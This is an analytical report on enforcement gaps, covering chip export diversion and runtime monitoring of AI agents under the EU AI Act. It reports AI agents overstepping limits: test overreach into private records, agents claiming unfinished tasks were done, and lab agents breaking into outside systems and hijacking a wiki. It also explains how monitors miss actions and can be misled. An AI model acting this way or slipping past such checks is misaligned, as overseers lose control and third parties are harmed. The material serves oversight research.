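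Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed still imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). McGuire explains that other Nvidia customers continued to supply it. A manufacturer's refusal to sell to a suspicious buyer does little if its customers keep selling to that buyer.

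Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that he also said Nvidia had complied with export controls. A manufacturer can obey the rules while its customers' customers break them. According to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026), Huang called the supply chain very complicated and pointed out that Nvidia sells chips to other companies, which assemble the computers.

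Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire describes Huang's answers as evasive. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asks whether companies can be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight". A law that depends on what exporters know already requires a lot of trust in them, and McGuire regards the affair as a warning against leaving enforcement to private firms.

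### Named users, their affiliates and use after delivery

Governments respond to diversion partly by listing those involved. BIS has added more than 815 parties in Russia, Belarus and other countries to the Entity List for helping Russia's war effort. But a listed buyer can get around the listing by setting up a company under another name.

The effect of a listing also depends on how often BIS grants licences. BIS says that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 for companies on the Entity List, and that BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. In written testimony to a House committee in July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that earlier officials had been "rubber-stamping" licences (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He was asking for a larger budget at the time.

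In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to deal with new company names through the affiliates rule, which would extend the restrictions on certain listed companies to any company in which they own at least 50%. If a listed manufacturer owned 60% of a trading company, an exporter would need a licence to supply the trading company too, even though it appears on no list. BIS suspended the rule for a year that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027, so the rule is not in force as of early December 2026. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce. The timing of an enforcement measure can therefore depend on trade talks as well as on the risk of diversion.

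Even when an ownership test applies, it can miss influence gained through lending. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as security, which may give a lender a lot of influence without any shares. US controls also don't prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. Aivres, one of Megaspeed's main suppliers, was a US affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List, but Nvidia's other customers could still sell it chips without a licence.

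BIS has also begun to regulate what buyers do with chips after delivery. In January 2026 it replaced its presumption of refusing licences to export certain advanced chips to China with case-by-case review for exporters that meet set criteria, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The rule in the Federal Register requires the final recipient to screen its customers rigorously and prevent unauthorised remote access.

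A broader rule followed on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company could use chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre abroad will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The amount is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, based on the threshold given in the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

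The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 2,000 chips to a Chinese retailer to run such a system, and two years later the retailer starts training a large language model on them. The exemption would no longer cover the use, and the change might itself need a licence. But every chip would still be in its rack, so an officer who counted them would find nothing wrong. Someone would have to know what the chips were computing to notice the change.

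BIS also added a simpler control that doesn't depend on use. It now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have a high risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for buyers with US headquarters, subject to reporting. BIS has turned to destination, which is easy to check, where it could not rely on exporters to detect a bad end use.

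### Are leaky controls worth having?

Supporters of export controls can accept that chips reach China and still argue that the controls work, because smuggling adds expense and delay. Epoch AI's data provides some evidence of the added expense. In one case, chips that the manufacturer had sold for about $50 million were resold for $103 million. In another, the price rose from $180 million to $230 million. A Chinese company that pays double gets half as many chips for its budget. It may also have to do without the manufacturer's support, and its supply can stop if investigators find its broker.

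But two sales are a small sample, and a company with state backing may simply pay. At the top of Epoch AI's range, most of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 was smuggled, which would make it hard to say the control was working. At the bottom of the range, smuggling was a secondary source. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its controls had a positive effect on national security but does not estimate how much diversion they prevented.

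Critics argue that the controls mostly burden firms that obey them. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average. An exporter that reports a doubtful use may wait two months and lose the order, while a front company with convincing papers can get its goods at once. The exporter may also struggle to get advice. BIS's staff answered 35,516 questions from exporters by phone and email in fiscal 2025, almost 5,000 more than the year before, and one of the Mondaq articles criticises BIS for not mentioning guidance or support in its case for a larger budget.

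These objections are strongest when BIS chooses its targets badly, as the auditors found it did, because honest firms then bear the costs while determined buyers face few checks. But the objections don't show that the controls have no effect, because a front company still has to find a broker, forge documents and, if the indictment is right, build thousands of fake servers.

### Over-compliance

Some of the burden comes from over-compliance, in which exporters refuse lawful business or demand much more information than the rules require because they fear a violation. Suppose the dairy pump manufacturer would make $2,000 on an order, and a lawyer would charge $3,000 to look into a red flag. The cheapest choice is to refuse the order, even if the buyer is almost certainly a cheese factory. Large penalties strengthen this incentive. In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking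 equipment, agreed to pay a $252 million penalty for exports to a listed company.

The November rule gives data centres a similar reason for caution, because they must investigate whether a customer has a Chinese parent company, directly or indirectly. A small data centre might decide it's easier to turn away every customer with a Chinese director, although the rule covers only large amounts of computing power and doesn't depend on directors' nationality.

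Official figures don't show how common such refusals are, because BIS counts licences, checks, seizures and penalties but not the orders that exporters declined. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) describes a new law that requires yearly reports on end-use checks and on licence applications involving listed companies. Those reports will also omit cases such as an exporter refusing to sell pumps to a cheese factory, because no one applied for a licence and no law was broken.

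## Can a shift in function be detected at runtime?

The software around an AI agent can record or block its actions as they happen, which makes the agent's use easier to check in one respect than the use of chips in a data centre. An export officer who visits a data centre can count the chips but can't tell what they are computing. A firm can use the software around an agent to prevent some shifts in function by withholding the tools or data they need. It can try to detect the others by comparing the agent's behaviour with the behaviour its provider assessed.

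### Limiting what an agent can do

The simplest limit is an instruction, such as telling the office agent never to rank job applicants. But a model may not follow it, so Nannini and colleagues don't count it as a security control. They recommend setting limits in the interface through which the agent calls its tools. An agent that only summarises email would get a connection that can read the inbox but can't send or delete anything, whatever the model tries to do. The firm can also issue credentials for one action at a time, or reduce the agent's permissions after it has read text from an untrusted source.

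These limits work best when the unwanted use needs a special tool. An agent without access to the bank account can't pay an invoice. But ranking applicants only requires reading and writing text, which the office agent also does when it summarises mail. The firm would have to restrict the data instead, for instance by sending applications to a separate mailbox that the agent can't open. This would prevent cases B and C, but not case A, where the manager attaches the applications to a message. It would also stop the agent from acknowledging applications, a harmless and useful task.

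Limits take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that sandboxing its coding agent is safe, but that someone must configure each new capability and that any task needing network access breaks the isolation. Users also loosen the limits. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

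A more restrictive harness can also make an agent less useful. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents 648 test tasks that an agent could finish within its authority, each with a tempting shortcut outside it. In one example, an agent has the contact record it needs to draft an email, but also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox. A harness that separates planning from execution reduced such overreach by one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 61% of runs to 8%. But the model also finished fewer tasks without overreaching, about 21% of runs compared with 37% before, so the harness made the agent safer mostly by making it less able to do its job. These are stress tests, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

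### What to record

Cao and colleagues divide overreach into four kinds: using data or tools beyond what the task permits, extending the task itself, and continuing after it should have ended. Excess data access was the most common kind for nearly every model and tended to come early in a run, while extensions of the task came later. A log that recorded only the final email would therefore miss much of the overreach. To detect a shift in function, a firm would need to record at least:

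- each tool call, with its inputs and result, and whether the user or the agent initiated it
- the data the agent read and how sensitive it was
- the people affected, including outsiders such as job applicants
- the agent's stored notes, available tools and current rules.

The record should come from the mail server, calendar and other systems rather than from the agent's own account of its work. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported finishing tasks that the state of the system showed were unfinished.

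They also propose tagging each action at four levels: domain, process, decision type and the particular action. In case A, the tags might be human resources, recruitment, shortlisting and ranking these 40 applications. Lower levels inherit properties from higher ones, so if "shortlisting" carries the label "Annex III, point 4(a)", every ranking under it does too. The system can combine this label with runtime information, such as the model's confidence, to decide how much human oversight the action needs. If a provider had assessed an agent only for mail and calendars, its first action tagged "recruitment" would be a clear sign of a shift.

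However, a person or a system has to assign the right tag. In case C, the agent only moves messages up and down an inbox, so a tagging system would probably tag every action as "mail". The firm could notice the screening only if the log also showed that many of the messages near the bottom came from job applicants.

For comparison over time, Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versioned snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals. The provider would also track measures of behaviour against the assessed baseline and investigate any change above a threshold. If the agent in case C put 70% of applicants' messages on the first page in March and 15% in June, the difference would reveal the shift, and the snapshots would show which notes had appeared in between. But this comparison would be possible only if someone had decided in March to measure how the agent treated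 applicants, when its job was only to sort mail.

The baseline is also hard to establish. An agent that can choose among 10 tools at each of six steps has a million (10<sup>6</sup>) possible tool sequences, so a provider can test only a small sample. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) adds that open-ended tasks often have no clear standard for judging performance.

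### The Act's duties to log and monitor

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, partly so that providers can monitor the systems after sale. Nannini and colleagues think an agent's log must also make it possible to work out why the agent chose one tool over another or abandoned a plan. In April 2026 they judged that none of the common agent frameworks produced logs good enough for this.

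The European Union's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024) requires providers to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies. Storing logs without examining them would not be enough. The data may come from deployers, and the monitoring system must be proportionate to the risks. Snapshots and baseline measures would be one way to meet this duty, although the article doesn't prescribe them.

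Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. This may be difficult if the agent finds new tools at runtime. Nannini and colleagues see no way under the Act to make the operators of those tools cooperate without a prior contract.

Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, so they would not require the provider of an agent sold for email and scheduling to keep such records.

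### Rules over a sequence of actions

Even a complete log is of limited use if the monitor judges each entry separately. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential database and then sends an external email. Each action may be permitted, but together they may leak data. Ordinary access control can't prevent this without removing one of the permissions.

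Their solution is to write each rule, or policy, as a function of what the agent has already done:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's registered identity, including its purpose. P is the path, meaning the steps completed so far in the task with their inputs and outputs. The agent's proposed next action is s\*, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the firm's agents. The function returns the probability that s\* would break the rule. It must be deterministic, so that an auditor who enters the same facts gets the same result. Access control is a special case that ignores P and Σ and returns only 0 or 1.

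For the office agent, a rule might return 1 if the agent is about to invite or reject an applicant, it has read job applications during the task, and no human has approved the selection. In case B, the agent could still read the 40 applications and open the calendar, but the system would stop it before it sent the first invitation. A monitor that checked only the invitation would detect nothing unusual, because scheduling meetings is the agent's job.

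If several rules apply, the system combines their results:

v = 1 − (1 − π<sub>1</sub>)(1 − π<sub>2</sub>)…

If two rules return 0.2 and 0.5, the combined score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Depending on the combined score, the system allows the action, blocks it, or pauses to warn the agent or ask a person.

The firm also sets a risk budget, B, for all its agents together. The agents should do as much useful work as possible while keeping the expected number of tasks that break a rule at or below B. With a budget of 0.1, the firm could run 50 tasks at once if each had a score of 0.002. The firm can't solve the problem by blocking everything, because the agents would then do no useful work.

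The framework shows why the order of actions matters, but its mathematics has two problems. The formula for v treats the rules as independent, so two rules that each give a 0.5 chance of the same leak produce a score of 0.75. The budget also counts only the score at a task's last step, and the paper's rule against data leaks returns 0 for any action that doesn't send data outside the firm. An agent that leaked a file and then saved a harmless note could therefore finish with a score of 0. Using the highest score from the whole task would fix the second problem.

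A harder problem is that the budget is meaningful only if the scores are real probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. Two of them work for Kyvvu, a company that is developing such a system. Kyvvu currently treats the scores in its product as severity ratings because the data to calibrate them doesn't exist yet.

Their path also covers only one task, while the preference in case C develops over months of separate tasks. They accept that fixed rules may miss gradual drift if every step scores below the threshold, and suggest building a profile of each agent over repeated runs.

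### Tests of runtime monitors

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, tested a monitor that follows an agent's whole sequence of actions. They ran Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated tasks and tracked the most sensitive data it had read, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible. They used 285 of the runs to estimate how likely each combination of these was to lead to a violation within the next few steps, and the other 72 to test the monitor.

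| Monitor | Violations caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Path-based monitor | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Language model judging one action at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| The same model, shown the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |

The type of task explains most of this result, so it is weaker support for judging paths than it looks. Across all 357 runs, the agent committed a violation in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, regardless of what the agent did, would have caught 97% of violations and wrongly flagged 12% of safe runs. The monitor also needs the type of task as an input, and that may be what changes when an agent's function shifts.

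*AgentTether* (2026) describes a different method, which measures how close each action is in meaning to the agent's current goal. It applies the strictest threshold to destructive actions and the most lenient to information gathering, and a language model checks the high-risk cases. This could catch an agent that deletes files while arranging a meeting. It would probably not catch case B, because comparing applications is close in meaning to filling a vacancy and is mostly information gathering.

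No one appears to have published a test of whether a monitor can detect an agent moving from an ordinary use to one listed in Annex III. Existing tests mostly concern leaks, destructive commands and unauthorised access, which are easier to define.

### False alarms

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose a provider's agents carry out 1,000,000 tasks a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are high-risk, and a monitor catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the other 999,000. It finds 950 high-risk tasks and raises 19,980 false alarms, so about 4.5% of its flags are correct.

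A second check on the flagged tasks can remove most false alarms. Anthropic uses two stages to decide whether its coding agent may take an action. The first is quick and flags readily. It wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second rechecks only the flagged actions, and removes about 95% of the false alarms but also about 11% of the correct flags. Together, the two stages wrongly block 0.4% of harmless actions and miss 17% of dangerous ones.

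If a second check worked equally well in the invented example, the results would be:

| | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk tasks found | 950 | 844 |
| High-risk tasks missed | 50 | 156 |
| False alarms | 19,980 | 940 |
| Share of flags that are right | 4.5% | 47% |
| Full-time reviewers, at two minutes per flag | 88 | 8 |

The provider needs far fewer reviewers but misses three times as many high-risk tasks. The second check can't catch the 50 tasks the first one missed, because it never examines them. The calculation is only a rough guide, since Anthropic measured the dangerous actions on 52 examples, all from coding.

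Another option is to monitor only the agents most likely to do high-risk work, such as those in HR departments. If 1% of their tasks were high-risk, about 32% of the tasks flagged by the first monitor alone would be high-risk. But this would miss an agent that started screening applicants for a manager in another department.

How much a false alarm matters also depends on what happens next. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer one, and the system escalates to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A mistaken block therefore leads to one retry, while a mistaken finding that an agent has become high-risk could mean weeks of legal work for a firm.

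### Surveillance of workers and customers

A log detailed enough to reveal a shift in function also contains private messages, job applications and a record of when each employee works. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that the firm keep basic information about each action widely available to auditors, but store the content separately under stricter controls and open it only to investigate an incident.

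This helps, but the basic information can be revealing too. A list of times and recipients is enough to compare how quickly employees answer email. If the firm began using software to evaluate its staff from that list, the monitoring system could itself acquire a purpose listed in Annex III. The firm could reduce this risk by deleting names early and reporting only totals, such as the share of applicants' messages that the agent put on the first page, but this would make it harder to tell an applicant what had happened to their application.

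### Agents that run outside the monitor's reach

A monitor can only check actions that pass through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) notes that an agent may be able to act through routes other than the tool calls a company's control system inspects. An agent that can run code, for example, might contact a website directly instead of using the approved browser. The paper's software compares what a control inspects with what the operating system records, so that developers can publish which routes their products cover.

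If the whole agent runs on a customer's own computer, the user may be able to switch the monitor off. The firm still has some control over shared services. Even a local agent needs credentials to read the firm's mailboxes, so the mail server can refuse or record its requests. But if a manager had already downloaded a set of CVs, nothing outside the computer would record the agent ranking them.

### Monitors that share the agent's errors

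Many monitors are themselves language models, so they may misread a situation the same way the agent does. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) warns that using one unpredictable model to judge another can compound the instability. An agent's explanation can also mislead a monitor, so Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own text. In Anthropic's tests, adding that text and the tools' results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

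This design can miss a change of function. In case B, the agent might rank the applicants in its own text and call a tool only to send the invitations. A classifier like Anthropic's would then receive the invitations but not the ranking.

Monitors without a language model avoid shared errors of this kind, but test results can overstate how well they work. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a simple monitor that stopped an agent from answering after repeated tool errors, or when an answer contained a number found in none of its sources. The monitor reduced the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%. But it withheld a third of all answers, and withholding the same number at random would have reduced the share to 37.1%, so only about 4 points of the 23-point reduction came from distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

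A human reviewer may not be much of a safeguard either. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and showed each one a clearly dangerous command among the usual requests for approval. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier caught 89%. The share that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Only six testers stopped a command that the classifier had allowed, so adding their review to the classifier would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point. Simon Willison, a software developer, agrees that constant requests for approval don't make people safe, but points out that the classifier lets 11% of the dangerous commands through.

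People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve a whole plan than a single action. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to approve single actions. A firm might therefore get better oversight by asking a manager once whether the agent should help choose whom to interview than by asking the manager to approve every email it sends.

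## Where does enforcement of the AI Act leave gaps for agents?

If a firm has no monitors, or its monitors miss a change in function, a public authority might still discover that an office agent is ranking job applicants. Which authority would do so depends on who made the agent, who made its model and who is using it.

### Who supervises what

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. The Commission alone supervises the providers of general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office has also supervised most systems that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group. The European Commission's *Article 75* lists the exceptions.

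| Who | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | AI Office |
| Provider of an agent built on another company's model | National authority |
| Provider of an agent built on its own model | AI Office, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure and the administration of justice |
| Provider of an agent that is part of a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
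| Employer that uses any of these agents | National authority, unless it belongs to the provider's corporate group |

None of the exceptions covers ordinary hiring. If Google sells an office agent built on Gemini, the AI Office supervises Google, and a national authority supervises an employer that uses the agent. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (Euronews, September 2026), so an agent that another company offers inside ChatGPT could come under the AI Office too.

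A change of purpose can make it unclear which authority is responsible. Suppose the employer uses Google's agent for hiring and becomes its provider under Article 25. Article 75 doesn't settle who would then supervise the employer. Supervision under that article depends on who developed the agent and the model, and Google developed both, so the AI Office might have to do it. But the employer has no control over the model, which makes a national authority the more sensible choice.

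### Powers and fines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, sets out the AI Office's powers over the systems it supervises. The Office can order a company to explain a system, give access to it and preserve data. It can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can also make a company's promises legally binding, order corrections, and withdraw or recall a system. National authorities have broadly similar powers under the Act and general EU product law.

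For models, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights and to the computers that host it, and inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

The maximum fines are:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
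|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Wrong or misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |

The higher figure normally applies, but the lower one applies to small and medium-sized firms that break the rules on systems. A model provider can also be fined for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

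The AI Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover if the provider of a system resists an investigation or ignores an order. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion averages €100 million a day, so it could owe up to €5 million for each day it kept inspectors out. Its maximum fine for breaching a high-risk duty would be about €1.1 billion.

### Providers classify their own systems

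An authority can use these powers over a high-risk agent only if it knows the agent may be high-risk, and the provider classifies the agent first. The 2026 amendment made high-risk agents harder to identify by shortening the EU database entry that a provider files when it claims an exemption. For example, the entry no longer includes a summary of the provider's reasons. The European Commission presents this change as reducing the registration burden. Authorities can still ask for the full reasoning, but they have less information for deciding which providers to ask.

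Small companies have weak incentives to classify their agents correctly. Suppose a vendor with a turnover of €10 million wrongly classifies its hiring agent as exempt from the high-risk duties. The maximum fine for breaching those duties is €300,000. If there is a 1% chance that an authority will find the mistake, the expected fine is at most €3,000, which is probably much less than a proper conformity assessment would cost. The vendor also risks damage to its reputation and an order to comply, which this figure leaves out. But having an authority approve every classification in advance would take far more staff and delay many harmless products.

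### Late rules and unfinished standards

The high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, so authorities can't penalise anyone for breaching them before then. The grace period for older systems extends this gap. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring agent in November 2027, it can keep selling copies of the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

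This rule is hard to apply to agents. Providers may replace the underlying model every few months, and it is unclear when a replacement changes the design enough to end the exemption. Notes an agent stores about a manager's habits would hardly count as a design change, even if they changed what the agent did. An agent whose behavior drifts in this way could therefore keep its exemption longer than one whose provider regularly improves it.

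Harmonised standards are meant to give providers and authorities a common technical benchmark. A provider that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The one finished standard, on quality management, covers how a company organises its compliance work. Authorities can't use it to determine how accurate an agent must be or how closely a person must oversee it.

In May, Gardhouse and Oueslati called for the standards to address agents explicitly by explaining how people can oversee an autonomous agent, how providers should manage data that an agent collects in changing contexts, and how to measure accuracy on open-ended tasks. They also point out that Article 14 requires a stop button as if stopping a system were simple. Stopping the agent in case B would not withdraw the interview invitations it had already sent.

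The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, three months before the high-risk rules start to apply. The guidance will include a voluntary template, so providers can adapt their plans to their own products. This is useful because agents differ so much, but it will make it harder for authorities to compare different providers' figures on drift.

### Staff and expertise

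Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their national authorities, according to EU Reporter. The EU later cited delays in setting them up as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. A designated authority still needs staff who can read an agent's logs and compare versions of its memory, as well as lawyers who can check its manual.

The European Commission says the AI Office has more than 125 staff, but the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported at the end of that month that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even 74 people would be a small team for the whole market, especially now that the AI Office also supervises agents built by model developers.

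The amendment helps somewhat by requiring that the AI Office receive adequate resources, subject to the EU budget, and by letting it appoint outside experts. The Office can also recover the cost of its supervision from a company that breaks the rules, but only after it has found the violation.

### What investigators can see

An authority can read an agent's manual, technical documentation and test results, but these describe the product as its provider sold it. In case C, an investigator who tested a fresh copy would see only an agent that sorts mail, because the copy would lack the firm's stored notes.

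The AI Office can inspect a running model and evaluate how it behaves, but an evaluation in October can't show what an agent did in an employer's mailbox in June. An investigator needs the employer's records to establish that. Those records may not exist, because Article 26 doesn't require an employer to keep logs if its agent isn't high-risk. An order to preserve data can't recover logs that were never kept or have already been deleted.

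Other authorities may have even less information. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can go through the market surveillance authority to obtain documents created under the AI Act, but few such documents exist for an ordinary office agent. According to Gardhouse and Oueslati, the Act also exempts private employers' systems from its required assessment of effects on fundamental rights, even when the systems are high-risk.

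The AI Office can enter premises only in the EU, so it can't enter a data centre in California. It can request information from a foreign company, but there may be no company that controls the copies of a freely downloadable model. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argues that the duty to appoint an EU representative has little effect once people can copy a model's weights as a file.

### How would case C reach an authority?

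Enforcement would most likely start with a complaint. Suppose that in 2028 a job applicant notices that the firm seems to interview only people from two or three employers. The Act lets her complain to a market surveillance authority, but she would first have to suspect that software was involved. She couldn't tell whether software had put her message on the second page of an inbox or a busy manager had ignored it.

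If she does complain, the national authority can question the firm. But if the agent's provider also made its model, only the AI Office can act against that provider. The national authority can ask it to, but must supply the facts, the rules that the provider allegedly broke and good reasons to suspect a breach. The AI Office then has up to four months to decide whether to take the case, by which time someone else will probably have the job.

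The request may also fail because the authority cannot name a high-risk duty that anyone has broken. This could happen if the provider consistently excluded hiring and nobody at the firm chose to screen applicants.

Incident reporting is another possible route, since providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, which can include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. But the provider in case C has no such duty because its agent isn't high-risk, and the provider may not know about the screening. Whistleblowing has the same problem, since nobody at the firm knows there is anything to disclose.

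### The first requests for information

The summer of 2026 was the first practical test of the AI Office's powers, but only its powers over models. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* puts the number of recipients at more than 30.

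The requests covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays from the same story that the AI Office had requested information about the break-ins because it considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described requests on much the same subjects as those in August, so they may not have been new.

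The AI Office acted quickly, sending its first requests three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. But these requests only gather information. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calls them necessary but insufficient for enforcing the Act (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. On this view, the duties cover a model that breaks into another company's systems during a test, even if the public has never used the model.

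The AI Act's scope clause leaves some uncertainty about whether the Act covers unreleased models. The clause applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts haven't agreed on how the AI Office's powers apply to these models.

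The Commission's reading is easiest to defend for a model that its developer later releases. The developer has to assess systemic risks at some point, and it would make little sense to ignore what happened in training. The reading is harder to defend for a model that a company builds only for internal research, like one of those in the Anthropic incidents. Such a model may never reach the market, in which case the AI Office can't withdraw or recall it.

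It might still demand that the developer reduce the risks. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the developer fixes a safety problem. That would address the cause of a test break-in more directly than a sales ban, but regulators would first need to establish that the Act covers the model.

### The missing incident report

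Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had misused RubyGems, a site for sharing software, in May, according to The Brussels Times (*OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

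Soares says the Act requires the report. Euractiv is more cautious, noting that the law doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before it must be reported. The site had to suspend new registrations for four days and remove more than 500 malicious files, which is a good reason to report the incident. The reporting duty already applied in May, but the AI Office couldn't yet fine anyone for breaching it.

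OpenAI did report another incident, in which its agents took over an unused German wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts. The EU's voluntary code of practice for model providers sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident fits neither category well, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission wouldn't disclose when it received the report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

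Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report its agents' break-in at the software company Hugging Face, but that similar incidents in future may not be reportable. An agent can do something its developer never intended without causing the kind of damage that triggers a report.

### Are the AI Office's powers enough?

On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called the AI Act "fully enforced" and noted that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. "Fully enforced" is an exaggeration, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The claim is reasonable for models, though, because the Commission can inspect them in detail, impose large fines and block sales.

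Some critics accept this and focus on how the Commission uses its powers. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. Pandit doubts that market restrictions are effective, because a provider can claim to have fixed the problem or replace the model.

Neither view is much help in understanding office agents. Everything the AI Office did in the summer concerned models and risks such as loss of control. An authority could supervise OpenAI's models perfectly and still not learn that a customer's agent was screening job applicants, because the screening depends on how the customer uses the agent.

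### Which gaps are specific to agents?

Many of these gaps would exist even if every AI product did only one job. The maker of a simple CV sorter also classifies its own product, has no high-risk duties yet and is waiting for standards. The same understaffed authorities will supervise it. Uncertainty about unreleased models also affects the whole Act, but it matters more for agents because a model that can act online can harm outsiders before release.

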